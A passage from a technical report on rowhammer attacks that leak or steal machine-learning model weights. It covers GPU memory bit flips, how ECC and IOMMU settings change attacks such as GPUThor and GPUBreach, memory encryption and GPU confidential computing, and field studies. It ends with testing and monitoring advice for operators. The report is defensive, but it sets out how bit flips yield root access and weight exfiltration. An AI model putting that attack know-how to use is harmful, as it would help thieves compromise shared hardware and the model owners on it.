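The attacker would also have trouble opening the right rows. RAMBleed and DeepSteal used rows that the attacker and the victim shared, but a 2 KB GPU row probably lies within a single 2 MB page. If so, the attacker would have no permission to read any part of a row that contains weights, and would have to rely on the model's own reads to open it. This is an inference from row and page sizes, and it might not hold under an unusual address mapping.

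The flips depend on neighbouring data. In the GPUThor tests, more than half of all flips occurred when the target row held only 1s and the hammered row only 0s. Some rows flipped only with certain patterns. GPUThor suggests that this dependence could leak the contents of neighbouring rows, but leaves the question to future work.

### What happens with error correction on

GDDR6 cards apply a SECDED code to every 16 bytes. This was enough to stop the GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach attacks as published, because their bit flips were too sparse to defeat it.

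With error correction off, GPUThor's tests found 387 places where two bits flipped within the same 16 bytes and two places where three did. The most vulnerable card, the A5000, had 306 of the double flips and both of the triple ones. These results only show where error correction would be likely to fail, though some press accounts treat them as errors that got past it.

The developers could turn error correction on only for their own A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not allow it. They hammered four banks and got these results:

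| Flips in the same 16 bytes | Number found | What the card does | Access gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | not reported | repairs the bit and continues | none |
| two | 94, of which 26 were suitable for page tables | stops all programs after about 10 milliseconds | root, but only with the IOMMU off |
| three | 1, which was suitable for page tables | changes a fourth bit and continues | root, even with the IOMMU on |

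The double errors are exploitable because the card's programs keep running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects the error, and can use the corrupted page table in that time. With the IOMMU off, the attacker gained root access in less than one millisecond and kept it after the card had stopped. As with GPUBreach, the attacker must already know where the operating system keeps the relevant data.

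The triple error is more dangerous because the card corrects it wrongly and keeps running. GPUBreach's method gained root access with both error correction and the IOMMU on.

GPUThor reached root access on real hardware with error correction on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* overstates this by saying that it did so on all four cards, when only the A6000 had error correction on. Kaspersky's article on the attack, also titled *GPUThor*, calls it "partially effective", which is reasonable for a result from one card but understates the risk to A6000 owners.

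The tests found only one triple flip on the A6000. If its other banks are similar, it would have about 96 places with triple flips across its 384 banks, but with a single observation, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from two to 500. The A5000 is probably at greater risk, since two of its four tested banks had triple flips.

### What error correction means for a thief

Error correction makes preparing to steal weights take much longer. Preparation on an A6000 takes about a minute without error correction, but when it was on, finding suitable combinations of bit flips without crashing the card took about four days. The attack itself then took less than two minutes.

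A double error also leaves too little time to copy a large model directly. An attacker reading 7 to 20 GB per second could copy 70 to 200 MB in 10 milliseconds, at most about 1% of a 16 GB model. To get the rest, the attacker would have to crash the card about a hundred times or use root access to read the model's file from disk. Turning on the IOMMU as well blocks the published way of getting root access from a double error.

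A triple error has no such time limit, because the card keeps running. An attacker who found one could copy the whole model as in GPUBreach, but nobody has demonstrated this combination. The GPUThor experiment with error correction also relied on one user having the machine to themselves, which made the position of data in memory predictable. Placing page tables correctly would be harder on a card with several active customers.

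An attacker can detect repaired flips on a GPU too. The card counts its repairs, and any user can read the counter. The attacker's program also takes 7.6 milliseconds to finish instead of 4.5 when a repair occurs, although the repaired read itself takes no longer than a normal one, unlike on the servers that Kwong and colleagues and Kamadan and colleagues tested. If someone developed bit inference for GPUs, error correction alone would probably not stop it.

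An operator can watch the same counter for signs of an attack. The A6000 produced about 1,500 flips an hour in the GPUThor tests without error correction, so the number of repairs should rise quickly during an attack. The operator would have to check the counter often, because it becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

Double errors are easier to notice. They occurred about once an hour on the A6000, and each one stopped the card until someone reset it. During the reset, the card replaces the affected row with a spare, but each bank has only eight spares. After the ninth error in one bank, which took 18 hours of hammering, the card reports that it can't replace any more rows. Operators should treat that report as a possible sign of an attack, but a triple error sets off none of these warnings.

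### Nvidia's advice and its cost

In a July 2025 security notice, after the GPUHammer attack, Nvidia recommended turning on error correction. The advice was sound at the time, and following it would have stopped all three attacks published in April 2026.

Error correction takes up 6.25% of a GDDR6 card's memory, or 3 GB on an A6000, and can slow models by up to 10%. In the worst case, a service that needs nine cards without it would need ten. This overhead is modest for valuable weights, but many cards run without error correction, and customers of the cloud provider in the GPUThor study could not turn it on.

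The GPUThor team told Nvidia about the attack on 29 April 2026. According to CyberInsider (2026), they kept it secret until Nvidia had updated its guidance in August. The Next Web dates the updated notice to 21 August, four days before the paper came out. The paper concludes that error correction is not a secure defence for these cards. Error correction is still worth turning on, because it increases the attacker's preparation time from one minute to days and makes most failed attempts visible.

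The team will present GPUThor at a conference in The Hague in November 2026 and has promised to publish its code. The code for GPUBreach and GDDRHammer is already public. Once GPUThor's is too, attackers will no longer need to work out how to hammer these cards effectively.

### HBM, GDDR6X and GDDR7

The evidence for other kinds of GPU memory consists mostly of tests that found nothing:

| Memory | Cards tested | Result |
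|---|---|---|
| HBM2e | A100 (GPUHammer) | no flips |
| HBM2 | A30 (GPUThor) | no flips |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 (GPUThor) | no flips |
| GDDR6 on newer cards | L4, L40 and several RTX Ada models (GPUThor) | no flips |
| HBM3 and GDDR7 | none in these studies | unknown |

GPUThor tested only 1 GB of each of these cards, using patterns tuned to the TRR in the older ones. Two cards of the same generation as the vulnerable ones, an A10 and a laptop RTX 3080, also showed no flips, so the type of memory is not the only factor. Some of the results may be due to differences in TRR or to RFM, which some GDDR6X chips use.

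HBM consists of ordinary DRAM cells, so there is no reason to think it is immune to rowhammer. Lin and colleagues note that Nvidia's 2025 notice lists four generations of GPUs as possibly affected, including Hopper and Blackwell, the newest. No published attack works on HBM cards, but a better hammering pattern could change that as quickly as it did for the A6000.

HBM3 and GDDR7 chips have on-die error correction in addition to the card's. This makes bit flips that an attacker can use rarer but does not rule them out, as Phoenix showed on DDR5, which also has on-die error correction.

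Server cards from the A100 onwards also try to stop only the program that ran into an uncorrectable error, while the others continue. This protects a model's users from outages, but it could help a thief, because failed attempts would no longer crash the model and alert its operator. Triple errors can still get past the card's error correction unnoticed, according to the GPUThor paper.

### Sharing a card between customers

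Cloud providers have several ways to divide a GPU between customers, and they offer very different protection against page-table corruption.

| Arrangement | How it separates customers' memory | Does GPUBreach work? |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing: programs take turns | page tables only | yes |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS): programs run side by side | page tables only | yes |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG): fixed shares of the card | page tables and separate shares of memory | not tested |
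| Virtual GPUs that take turns | page tables and the provider's hypervisor | no, because unified memory is off |
| One customer per card | no other customer's data is on the card | only against the customer's own programs |

Time-slicing and MPS are mainly ways to use the processor more efficiently. Both keep all customers' data in the same memory, separated only by page tables. The attack corrupts those tables, so neither arrangement protects weights from another customer.

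MIG is more promising. If each customer's share of memory is on separate chips or banks, a customer can hammer only rows in their own share, much as in Siloz. But an attacker could still corrupt a page table within that share and make it point to another customer's memory. MIG would stop this only if the hardware checks that every address lies within the customer's share. None of the GPU attacks described here was tried against MIG. It is available mainly on server cards with HBM, on which nobody has yet produced the bit flips such an attack needs.

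Time-sliced virtual GPUs resist GPUBreach only because Nvidia disables unified memory for them. An attacker who found another way to place page tables beside ordinary data might still succeed, so disabling it is weaker protection than physically separating the memory.

Giving each customer a whole GPU keeps other customers' programs away from the weights on it, but this is not enough if customers share the computer's operating system. An attacker who gains root access to the computer through one GPU could read the model's file from disk or take over the machine's other GPUs.

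## Does encrypting memory make the leaked bits useless?

Encryption defeats bit inference if the memory cells hold encrypted data. Cells in the attacker's sampling row still flip, but the flips reveal only ciphertext, which is useless without the key. Page-table corruption is harder to stop with encryption, because the hardware decrypts memory for any program whose page tables map to it. Giving each customer a separate key prevents one customer from reading another's data this way, but it doesn't protect programs that share a key from each other.

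Intel and AMD servers can encrypt main memory like this. Nvidia's H100 receives encrypted weights but keeps them unencrypted in its own memory while it uses them, and the newer B200 probably does the same.

### Two proposals from 2021

Rakin and colleagues proposed two encryption-based defences against DeepSteal. The first puts the model in an enclave, a region of memory that even the operating system cannot read. Intel's enclave technology, SGX, encrypts each page inside the processor before sending it to DRAM.

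They noted that programs in an enclave ran several times slower, and that under Windows an enclave could keep at most 96 MB of encrypted data in memory. ResNet-18 with 8-bit weights takes up 11 MB and would have fitted, but VGG-11 takes up 132 MB, so the system would have had to keep moving pages in and out.

That limit no longer rules out large models. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights inside SGX and inside TDX, a newer Intel technology that protects a whole virtual machine. Even at one byte per weight, the largest model takes up 70 GB, more than 700 times the old limit.

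The second proposal needs no enclave. The software keeps the weights encrypted in memory and decrypts each piece only when a computation needs it. Rakin and colleagues did not measure the slowdown, but they put the processor's time for one 16-byte block at 8 cycles. ResNet-18 has about 688,000 such blocks, so at 3 GHz a single core would need

688,000 × 8 / 3,000,000,000 ≈ 1.8 milliseconds

per query, if it handled one block at a time. A 14 GB language model would need 2.3 seconds for every word it produces, because it reads all its weights each time. Spreading the work over many cores or answering many queries together would reduce this.

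The software also has to keep the key out of DRAM. An AES key has at most 256 bits and stays in use all day, which makes it a much easier target for RAMBleed than a model. Keeping the key in the processor's registers is not quite enough, because the operating system copies registers to memory whenever it switches programs. Decrypted weights are less of a risk if the software overwrites them within one refresh window.

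### Why encryption works where scrambling fails

Scrambling fails because neighbouring rows usually get the same mask. Encryption instead mixes together all the bits in a block, which is 16 bytes long in AMD's SEV system. According to *Cipherfix* (2022), the encryption also depends on the block's physical address and a random number that the machine generates at startup. A single bit of ciphertext therefore reveals nothing about any particular bit of a weight.

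This removes the benefit of a partial theft. Suppose that an attacker recovered 90% of all the ciphertext bits in ResNet-18. The chance of having all 128 bits of a given block would be

0.9¹²⁸ ≈ 1 in 720,000,

so the attacker would have about one complete block of 16 weights in the whole model, and would still need the key to read it. DeepSteal's training method relies on knowing the signs of weights, and here it would have none to work with.

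Reading the ciphertext would also be harder if the controller encrypted the attacker's own memory, because the attacker could no longer choose the value stored in the usable cell. A flip would also garble the whole 16-byte block when it was decrypted, so the attacker could tell that one of its 128 bits had changed but not which one. This follows from how block encryption works, but none of the work described here has tried bit inference on encrypted memory.

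### One key for the whole machine

In the simplest design, the memory controller encrypts everything with one key. This protects against someone who removes the memory modules, and it should stop bit inference. It does not stop an attacker from reading weights through a corrupted page table. When the attacker's program reads from one of its own addresses, the altered table maps that address to a page of weights, and the controller decrypts the page because it cannot detect that the mapping is false.

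A single key does make it harder to corrupt the table in a useful way. A page-table entry takes up 8 bytes on ordinary PC and server processors, so a 16-byte block contains two. One flip turns both into random values. On a server with 128 GB of memory, a random entry lets a program read something only if the top 15 bits of its 52-bit physical address are all 0 and two permission bits are both 1. The chance is 1 in 2¹⁷, or about

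2 / 131,072 ≈ 1 in 65,000

for each flip. Without encryption, an attacker can pick a cell that changes just one bit of the address. With encryption, the attacker would have to corrupt tens of thousands of entries, and many failures would probably crash a program or the machine.

The estimate applies only to encryption that mixes the whole block. Some methods instead combine the data with a secret stream of bits, so flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips only the same bit of the decrypted data. A machine-wide key used that way would offer almost no protection against page-table corruption.

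### Separate keys and integrity checks

Gu, Valdez and colleagues explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that TDX and SEV give each protected virtual machine its own temporary key. The encryption engine is in the processor's memory controller. If one customer's corrupted page table points to another customer's weights, the controller decrypts them with the wrong key and returns noise.

Taking over the hypervisor doesn't help the attacker much either, because TDX and SEV treat the hypervisor as untrusted and never give it the keys. This would limit the damage from an attack like HyperHammer.

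| Protection | What bit inference reveals | What a read through a corrupted page table returns |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambling with the same mask for neighbouring rows | weights | weights |
| One key for the whole machine | ciphertext | weights |
| One key per virtual machine | ciphertext | noise from another virtual machine, weights from the same one |
| Enclave for the model | ciphertext | nothing readable, because the processor blocks access from outside |

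In DeepSteal, the attacker and victim ran under one operating system. Encrypting memory with a separate key for each virtual machine would have stopped the attacker from inferring bits in that experiment, but a program in the same virtual machine as the victim could still corrupt page tables and read the weights. An enclave also protects against such a program.

Encryption alone doesn't show whether someone has changed the data. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) traces most of the early attacks on AMD's SEV to this weakness. In some of them, a malicious hypervisor gained access to a virtual machine's memory by altering the tables that map it. AMD responded with SEV-SNP, which adds a table recording who owns each page. The processor checks this table before allowing a change.

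That table controls writes, but rowhammer flips bits without writing to them, so SEV-SNP's ownership check would probably not detect a flip. Detecting one requires a checksum on the data itself. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe TDX as detecting corrupted memory in hardware, but they tested only its speed.

An attacker can also use an integrity check to cause an outage. *Another Flip in the Wall of Rowhammer Defenses* (2017) cites SGX-Bomb, an attack that uses rowhammer to lock down the processor. For the owner of valuable weights, an outage is still much less harmful than theft of the model.

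Gu and colleagues list a dozen recent studies that found security problems in SEV-SNP or TDX. Fixing these problems takes updates to the processor's firmware and microcode, so an operator who relies on separate keys has to install those updates promptly.

### Comparing ciphertexts

SEV's encryption is deterministic, so writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer who sees the ciphertext before and after a write can tell whether the data changed. *Cipherfix* gives the example of encryption software that either swaps two values or leaves them alone, depending on one bit of a secret key. The software writes to memory in both cases to hide its choice, but unchanged ciphertext shows that no swap took place. Researchers have recovered whole keys from SEV-SNP virtual machines by watching repeated writes like these, and AMD has confirmed the weakness.

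Those attacks assume someone who can read the ciphertext directly, such as a malicious hypervisor. Rowhammer could in principle let an ordinary program read some of the ciphertext, but it appears that no one has published an experiment testing this. The method would probably be too slow to steal keys, because encryption software overwrites its working values long before RAMBleed could read them.

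Weights are an even poorer target. A service writes them once and then only reads them, so there are no changes to observe. Identical weights at different addresses also have different ciphertexts, so an attacker can't look for repeated values.

One narrow use remains on a machine with a single key. An attacker who suspects that a service runs a particular public model could infer some ciphertext bits from a page of its weights, later obtain the same physical page, write the public weights there and infer the same bits again. Suppose that each reading is 90% accurate. Two readings of the same ciphertext bit then agree with probability

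0.9² + 0.1² = 82%,

so about 33 of 40 bits would match if the guess was right, and about 20 if it was wrong. This would confirm the identity of a model that is already public, but it would not reveal any secret weights. A separate key for each virtual machine prevents even this, because the attacker's copy would have a different ciphertext.

### Is the GPU's own memory encrypted?

Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell cards have a confidential computing mode, which is meant to protect data in use even from the machine's owner. It works with TDX or SEV on the main processor. The virtual machine encrypts the weights before sending them to the card, and the card decrypts them on arrival. How the card handles the weights after that matters most for rowhammer.

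| Card | Link to the main processor | Links between cards | The card's own memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper, HBM) | encrypted | not encrypted | unencrypted but shielded |
| B200 (Blackwell, HBM) | encrypted | encrypted | probably unencrypted but shielded |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition (GDDR7) | encrypted | not supported in this mode | encrypted |

Gu and colleagues, who studied the H100, state that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory while the card works on them. Nvidia considers HBM safe from common physical probes because it is inside the same package as the GPU's processor. Nvidia therefore shields the memory with a firewall that blocks access from the main processor and other cards, but the memory cells still hold the weights in plaintext.

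In its August 2025 release notes, Nvidia (2025) states that the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic to its external memory chips. For Hopper and the B200, Nvidia mentions only encrypted transfers between the card and the virtual machine. This omission is the main reason to think that the B200 also leaves its HBM unencrypted.

Other documents are less clear. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) mention keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which could mean that either stored data or transfers are encrypted. Asad and Grunseid write that the B200 keeps weights encrypted in GPU memory, but they did not check any security property. Nvidia describes one customer's weights on its *Confidential AI Solutions* page as encrypted "throughout active inference", which can't be literally true of the memory cells on an H100.

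The shield still helps because it keeps the attacker away from the card. Nvidia assigns each GPU in this mode to a single virtual machine, so another customer cannot run a program on it to hammer its rows or corrupt its page tables. This protection is similar to renting a whole card, but it also stops the cloud provider's own software from reading the weights.

A malicious program inside the same virtual machine gets past the shield. If it could flip bits in HBM, it could corrupt a GPU page table, as in GPUBreach, and copy the weights in readable form. Memory encryption on the RTX PRO 6000 probably wouldn't prevent that copy, because the card has to decrypt memory for its programs. The encryption should still stop bit inference, and it would make a precise change to a page table harder if one flipped bit scrambles a whole block on decryption.

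The H100's protected memory may also be vulnerable at its edge, because the main processor can still access the unprotected part. A malicious host might try to hammer rows there that border the protected part. Even if someone learned to flip bits in HBM, only the outermost protected rows would be at risk.

The workstation cards on which GPUThor did flip bits belong to a generation before Hopper, so their owners cannot turn this mode on.

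A model's owner should also check that the mode is active before handing over the weights. The card produces a signed report of its state, and the owner can withhold the key to the model file until the report has been verified. Hopper and Blackwell cards also have a developer mode that keeps encryption on but re-enables performance counters that could leak information. The report shows whether the card is in this mode.

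### What it costs to run a model this way

Most recent measurements put the loss of throughput during inference, the normal use of a trained model, below 8%:

| Source | Set-up | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, language models | 4% to 8% |
| Nvidia | B300, 1,024 tokens in and 1,024 out | 2.0% to 7.5% |
| Nvidia | B300, 8,192 tokens in and 1,024 out | 1.0% to 3.6% |
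| Asad and Grunseid | four B200s, tuned software | about 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | eight B200s, tuned software | about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | one B200, unmodified software | 35% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | eight B200s, training | 10% to 13% |

The B300 figures come from Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, which advertises 98% of normal performance, though its 14 tests average 96%. Nvidia sells the cards, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so the university study by Chrapek and colleagues is the most independent of the three. Chrapek and colleagues also found that the performance loss shrinks as the service handles more queries together.

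*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested two smaller language models and found a clear increase in users' waiting time and lower throughput. It recommends measuring the overhead for each model separately instead of assuming a fixed figure.

Unmodified software slows down so much mainly because confidential mode makes the serving program wait while it copies each new token back from the card. Normally, the program would prepare the next step during the copy. On a single card running without this overlap, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of only about 2%. Each command the main processor sends to the card also takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, each step took 2.4 times as long as normal. When they grouped all the commands into one, the step took only 4% longer than normal.

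The card's calculations hardly slow down, because the card works on decrypted data in its own memory. With grouped commands and patched serving software, the performance loss on a single B200 fell below 1%. An operator who sees a loss of 30% or more should check the software settings before giving up on encryption.

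## How common are vulnerable machines, and how is one tested?

Whether encryption, guard rows or faster refresh is worth using depends partly on how likely a machine is to flip bits. In the largest field study so far, 93 of 822 computers had bit flips, or about one in nine. The true share is probably higher, because the study's tools failed to identify the memory layout in more than half of the runs.

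A repeatable bit flip proves that a machine is vulnerable, but finding no flips proves much less, because a test covers only the hammering patterns that the tester tried.

### A field study of 822 computers

For *FLIPPYRAM* (2026), Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues put an automatic test on about 3,000 USB sticks and handed them out at conferences and universities. Between December 2024 and June 2025, volunteers sent back 1,006 sets of results from 822 computers. The software used up to five tools to work out which addresses belong to which memory banks and rows, then ran up to seven hammering tools. A run took eight hours by default.

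| Group | Runs | Runs with flips | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,006 | 126 | 12.5% |
| DDR3 | 302 | 82 | 27.2% |
| DDR4 | 502 | 44 | 8.8% |
| DDR5 | 83 | 0 | 0% |
| Intel processors | 777 | 123 | 15.8% |
| AMD processors | 224 | 3 | 1.3% |

Laboratory studies of DDR4 have reported much higher shares, up to all 40 modules in the Blacksmith study. Much of the gap arises because the automated tools found the address mapping in only 453 runs, and five of the seven hammering tools need it. Heckel and colleagues put the share of vulnerable machines among those 453 at 27.8%, but they count all 126 runs with bit flips, including some in which the mapping failed. Their breakdown by processor implies that it failed in 29 of the 126, which leaves 97 of 453, or 21%.

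The low figure for AMD is weak evidence that those machines are safe, because ZenHammer, the attack written for AMD processors, appeared too late for the study to include. The study also found no flips in 83 runs on DDR5 machines. That suggests fewer than 4% of such machines are vulnerable to the seven tools it used, but researchers wrote those tools for older memory. Phoenix, a later attack, flipped bits in all 15 of the SK Hynix DDR5 modules its developers tested.

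Longer tests were more likely to produce bit flips, which occurred in 4.7% of the three-hour runs, 10.6% of the eight-hour runs and 30.7% of the 60-hour runs. One computer produced its first flip only after more than ten hours. However, the 60-hour runs took place in the researchers' own computer rooms, where the machines all had DDR4 memory of the same speed, so some of the increase may be due to those particular modules.

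The volunteers were mostly security researchers, students and enthusiasts. Heckel and colleagues argue that these people buy the same brands of processor and memory as everyone else, which is fair for home computers. But the study's results don't separate servers from other machines, so they provide little evidence about data centres.

The study may exaggerate the danger in one respect. Its software booted the computer from a USB stick and could reserve memory in 1 GB pages, which an ordinary program usually can't do without administrator rights. The three tools that worked best on DDR4 all need such pages, so an attacker who couldn't reserve them would have to find adjacent rows another way.

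Heckel and colleagues still regard 12.5% as a lower estimate. They think better tools could raise it to between 20% and 40%, though that range is their judgement rather than a measured result.

### Would these machines leak weights?

The study counted flips but did not try to read data. The next table applies the coverage ceiling formula to those counts, assuming that each flip came from a different usable cell.

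| Hammering tool | Runs with flips | Flips in total | Average per run | Coverage ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacksmith (DDR4) | 40 | 82,515 | 2,063 | 6% |
| RowhammerJS (almost all DDR3) | 49 | 586,139 | 11,962 | 31% |
| TRRespass (DDR4) | 2 | 46,486 | 23,243 | 51% |

DeepSteal gained little until it had half of the bits, and the ceiling reaches that level only in the two TRRespass runs. A few hours of automatic hammering would therefore rarely find enough cells for bit inference, though an attacker who kept searching would find more. A machine with 2,000 known flips is already in danger from page-table corruption.

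### How a cloud provider can test its servers

A proper test has to open the rows next to the one under test as fast as the memory allows. In *Are We Susceptible to Rowhammer?*, Cojocar, Kim and colleagues (2020) showed that earlier tests often did neither. They worked with a large cloud provider on three generations of Intel servers and six DDR4 modules with ECC, two from each of the three main manufacturers.

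The researchers measured hammering speed by recording the commands on the memory bus. The memory could accept about 167 activations between two refresh commands, but the best of the earlier hammering programs reached only about 110. The researchers' own program reached 159. A module may therefore pass a test that uses a slow program and still be vulnerable to a faster one.

To find out which rows are neighbours, researchers built a device that sits between the memory module and its slot and blocks refresh commands. They then hammered one row for 15 seconds. In one manufacturer's modules, about three-quarters of the bits flipped in each fully adjacent row, and less than 1% flipped in rows that were not adjacent at all.

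Some rows were split, with each half next to a different row. In one bank, half of row 7 was next to row 8 and the other half was next to row 2,040. A tester who assumed that neighbouring rows have consecutive numbers would miss row 2,040.

Once the map is complete, the test hammers the neighbours of each row for 128 milliseconds (two refresh windows) and then checks for bit flips. Testing one bank takes 11 hours and 36 minutes, and a module has 16 banks. The researchers cut the time for a whole module to under a day by testing eight banks at once and checking for flips less often.

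With ECC off and refresh at its normal rate, only one of the six modules produced any flips. It produced two, and neither appeared again. With a refresh window 3.5 times longer, the same module produced hundreds of flips and the other five still produced none.

### What a clean test leaves open

The 2020 test hammered as fast as possible but didn't try to get around targeted refresh. Five years later, Kamadan and colleagues used patterns designed to evade it and flipped bits in 24 of 30 server modules. Passing a fast test with a simple pattern therefore doesn't prove that a server is safe. The later study tested different modules, all from Hynix, so it doesn't prove that the six from 2020 were vulnerable.

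The six modules that had no bit flips in Kamadan and colleagues' server had the weakest cells of all. On a custom memory controller, they flipped after 18,000 to 19,000 activations on average, while the others needed 28,000 to 66,000. The six probably passed on the server because they contained a different version of targeted refresh, and a new hammering pattern could still cause flips there.

Partial tests are weaker still. Suppose that a module has ten vulnerable rows scattered at random over its 16 banks, and the operator tests one bank. The chance of missing all ten is

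(15/16)¹⁰ ≈ 52%.

The operator also has to turn ECC off during the test, because it would otherwise correct single-bit flips. On DDR5, on-die ECC can still hide flips even then.

Lengthening the refresh window is a useful stress test, and the firmware of many DDR4 machines allows a window up to about 3.5 times the normal length. Bit flips that appear only with a longer window are not an immediate danger, but they show that the module has little safety margin. Operators should run these tests on machines that hold no customer data.

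### What the error logs miss

Testing shows what could happen to a machine, while monitoring may show that an attack is under way. How much an operator can see depends mainly on ECC:

| Event | Memory without ECC | Server memory with ECC |
|---|---|---|
| One bit flips in the attacker's own page | no record | a corrected error |
| One bit flips in someone else's page | no record, perhaps a crash | a corrected error |
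| Several bits flip and the code detects them | no record, perhaps a crash | an uncorrectable error, usually a crash |
| Several bits flip and the code "repairs" the wrong ones | does not apply | at most an ordinary corrected error |

Bit inference leaves no entries in the error logs on memory without ECC. With ECC, the most dangerous event is a miscorrection, which can look exactly like a harmless correction.

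The location of errors can be more informative than their number. Kamadan and colleagues found that Linux's error-reporting code contains Intel's own address formulas for two generations of servers, so the system can identify the bank and row of each error. A failing cell should produce errors at the same address repeatedly, while errors that appear within minutes in many rows of one customer's memory look more like a search for weak cells. This rule is an inference, and no known study has tested how well it works. A few errors prove little, because ordinary programs have also caused flips by accident, as *HammerSim* notes.

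### Detecting the hammering itself

An operator can also look for unusual memory traffic. Hammering works only if each access gets past the processor's cache and reaches the DRAM, so it causes many cache misses, which processors count. *Signature Correction Attack on Dilithium Signature Scheme* (2022) cites a detector that identified rowhammer with 100% accuracy from a single counter of this kind. That experimental result is weak evidence that the detector would catch new hammering patterns or work on a busy server. Running a model also causes many cache misses, because the weights often don't fit in the cache.

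ANVIL, a detector from 2016, uses the processor's cache-miss counters to find memory rows that a program opens too often, then refreshes the neighbouring rows. According to Brasser and colleagues, it raises false alarms less than 1% of the time and slows programs by at most 8%.

A false alarm in ANVIL causes only an unnecessary refresh, but the same false-alarm rate would be a problem for a provider that evicts customers. Suppose that one customer in 1,000 is an attacker, and that the detector always catches attackers but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 1,000 customers, it would raise about 11 alarms, of which only one would be correct. The provider should therefore examine the error logs more closely after an alarm before evicting anyone.

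Detectors of this type also have gaps. To avoid false alarms, ANVIL ignores cases where a program concentrates on a single row of a bank, and *Another Flip in the Wall of Rowhammer Defenses* describes an attack that does this. The processor's counters don't cover memory accesses by devices such as network cards, or anything that happens inside a graphics card. Cojocar and colleagues' fastest program in 2020 contained no ordinary reads or writes, so a detector that looks for those might miss it.

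In 2020, Cojocar and colleagues knew of no evidence that anyone had used rowhammer outside research. This is only weak evidence that nobody had, because many such attacks could have gone unnoticed.

### Case 1: a shared DDR4 server with ECC and a small model

The operator should first check that the server logs the memory errors it corrects and halts when it finds one it can't correct. In the ECCploit experiments, one server neither logged uncorrectable errors nor halted after them. Without these signals, an attack could go on unnoticed for weeks.

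The next step is to identify the processor and the memory. Researchers have got false data past ECC on servers with Intel's Skylake and Cascade Lake processors and Hynix modules. An operator with such servers should test a spare module of the same type with ECC off, using patterns that evade targeted refresh. On Kamadan and colleagues' server, 18 of the 24 vulnerable modules averaged at least two flips per row, so a good test will usually find flips in the first few rows of a vulnerable module.

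If a test produces repeatable bit flips on a machine with one of these two processor generations, the operator should stop sharing that machine. On other processors, the same result is a reason to replace the memory. Dark Reading's *Rowhammer Vulnerability Can Bypass ECC Memory Chips* reports similar advice from the ECCploit researchers, who recommend keeping ECC but phasing out susceptible memory. Until the new modules arrive, the operator can lock the weights in place in memory to make it harder for an attacker to infer their bits.

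Operators should also stop sharing a machine after a burst of corrected errors across many rows or repeated crashes from uncorrectable errors, at least until they have found the cause.

### Case 2: a DDR5 cloud host

There is no good test for whether a machine is vulnerable, and a clean result from the older tools is very weak evidence that it is safe. The first things to check are therefore the make and date of its memory. The modules known to be vulnerable to the Phoenix attack are SK Hynix ones made from 2021 to 2024.

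If the host has such modules, the provider should triple the refresh rate and confirm after each firmware update that the setting still applies. It should also check whether each virtual machine has its own encryption key, which would keep other customers from reading the weights.

If a bit flip is repeatable at the higher refresh rate, customers should not share any host where they have a common encryption key or no encryption. If they have separate keys, they can probably keep sharing the host, but the model's owner should not let anyone else run programs in the model's virtual machine. Customers can't run most of these checks themselves and have to ask the provider for the answers.

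### Case 3: a workstation GPU with several users

The operator should first look up the card's model. If it is an RTX A6000, A5000, A4500 or A4000, no further test is necessary, because GPUThor flipped bits on all four. Users who don't trust one another should not share such a card while it holds valuable weights.

On any other card, a single repeatable bit flip with error correction off should be enough reason to stop sharing the card. A test that finds no flips is a poor reason to keep sharing it, because the number of flips found on the A6000 rose steeply when the hammering method improved.

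If sharing must continue for a while, the operator should turn on error correction and the IOMMU and read the card's error counters every few minutes. The operator should treat any of the following as a reason to remove the weights: a rapid rise in repaired errors, a second uncorrectable error, or a report that the card has run out of spare rows. None of these signals would reveal a triple flip that the card repairs wrongly.
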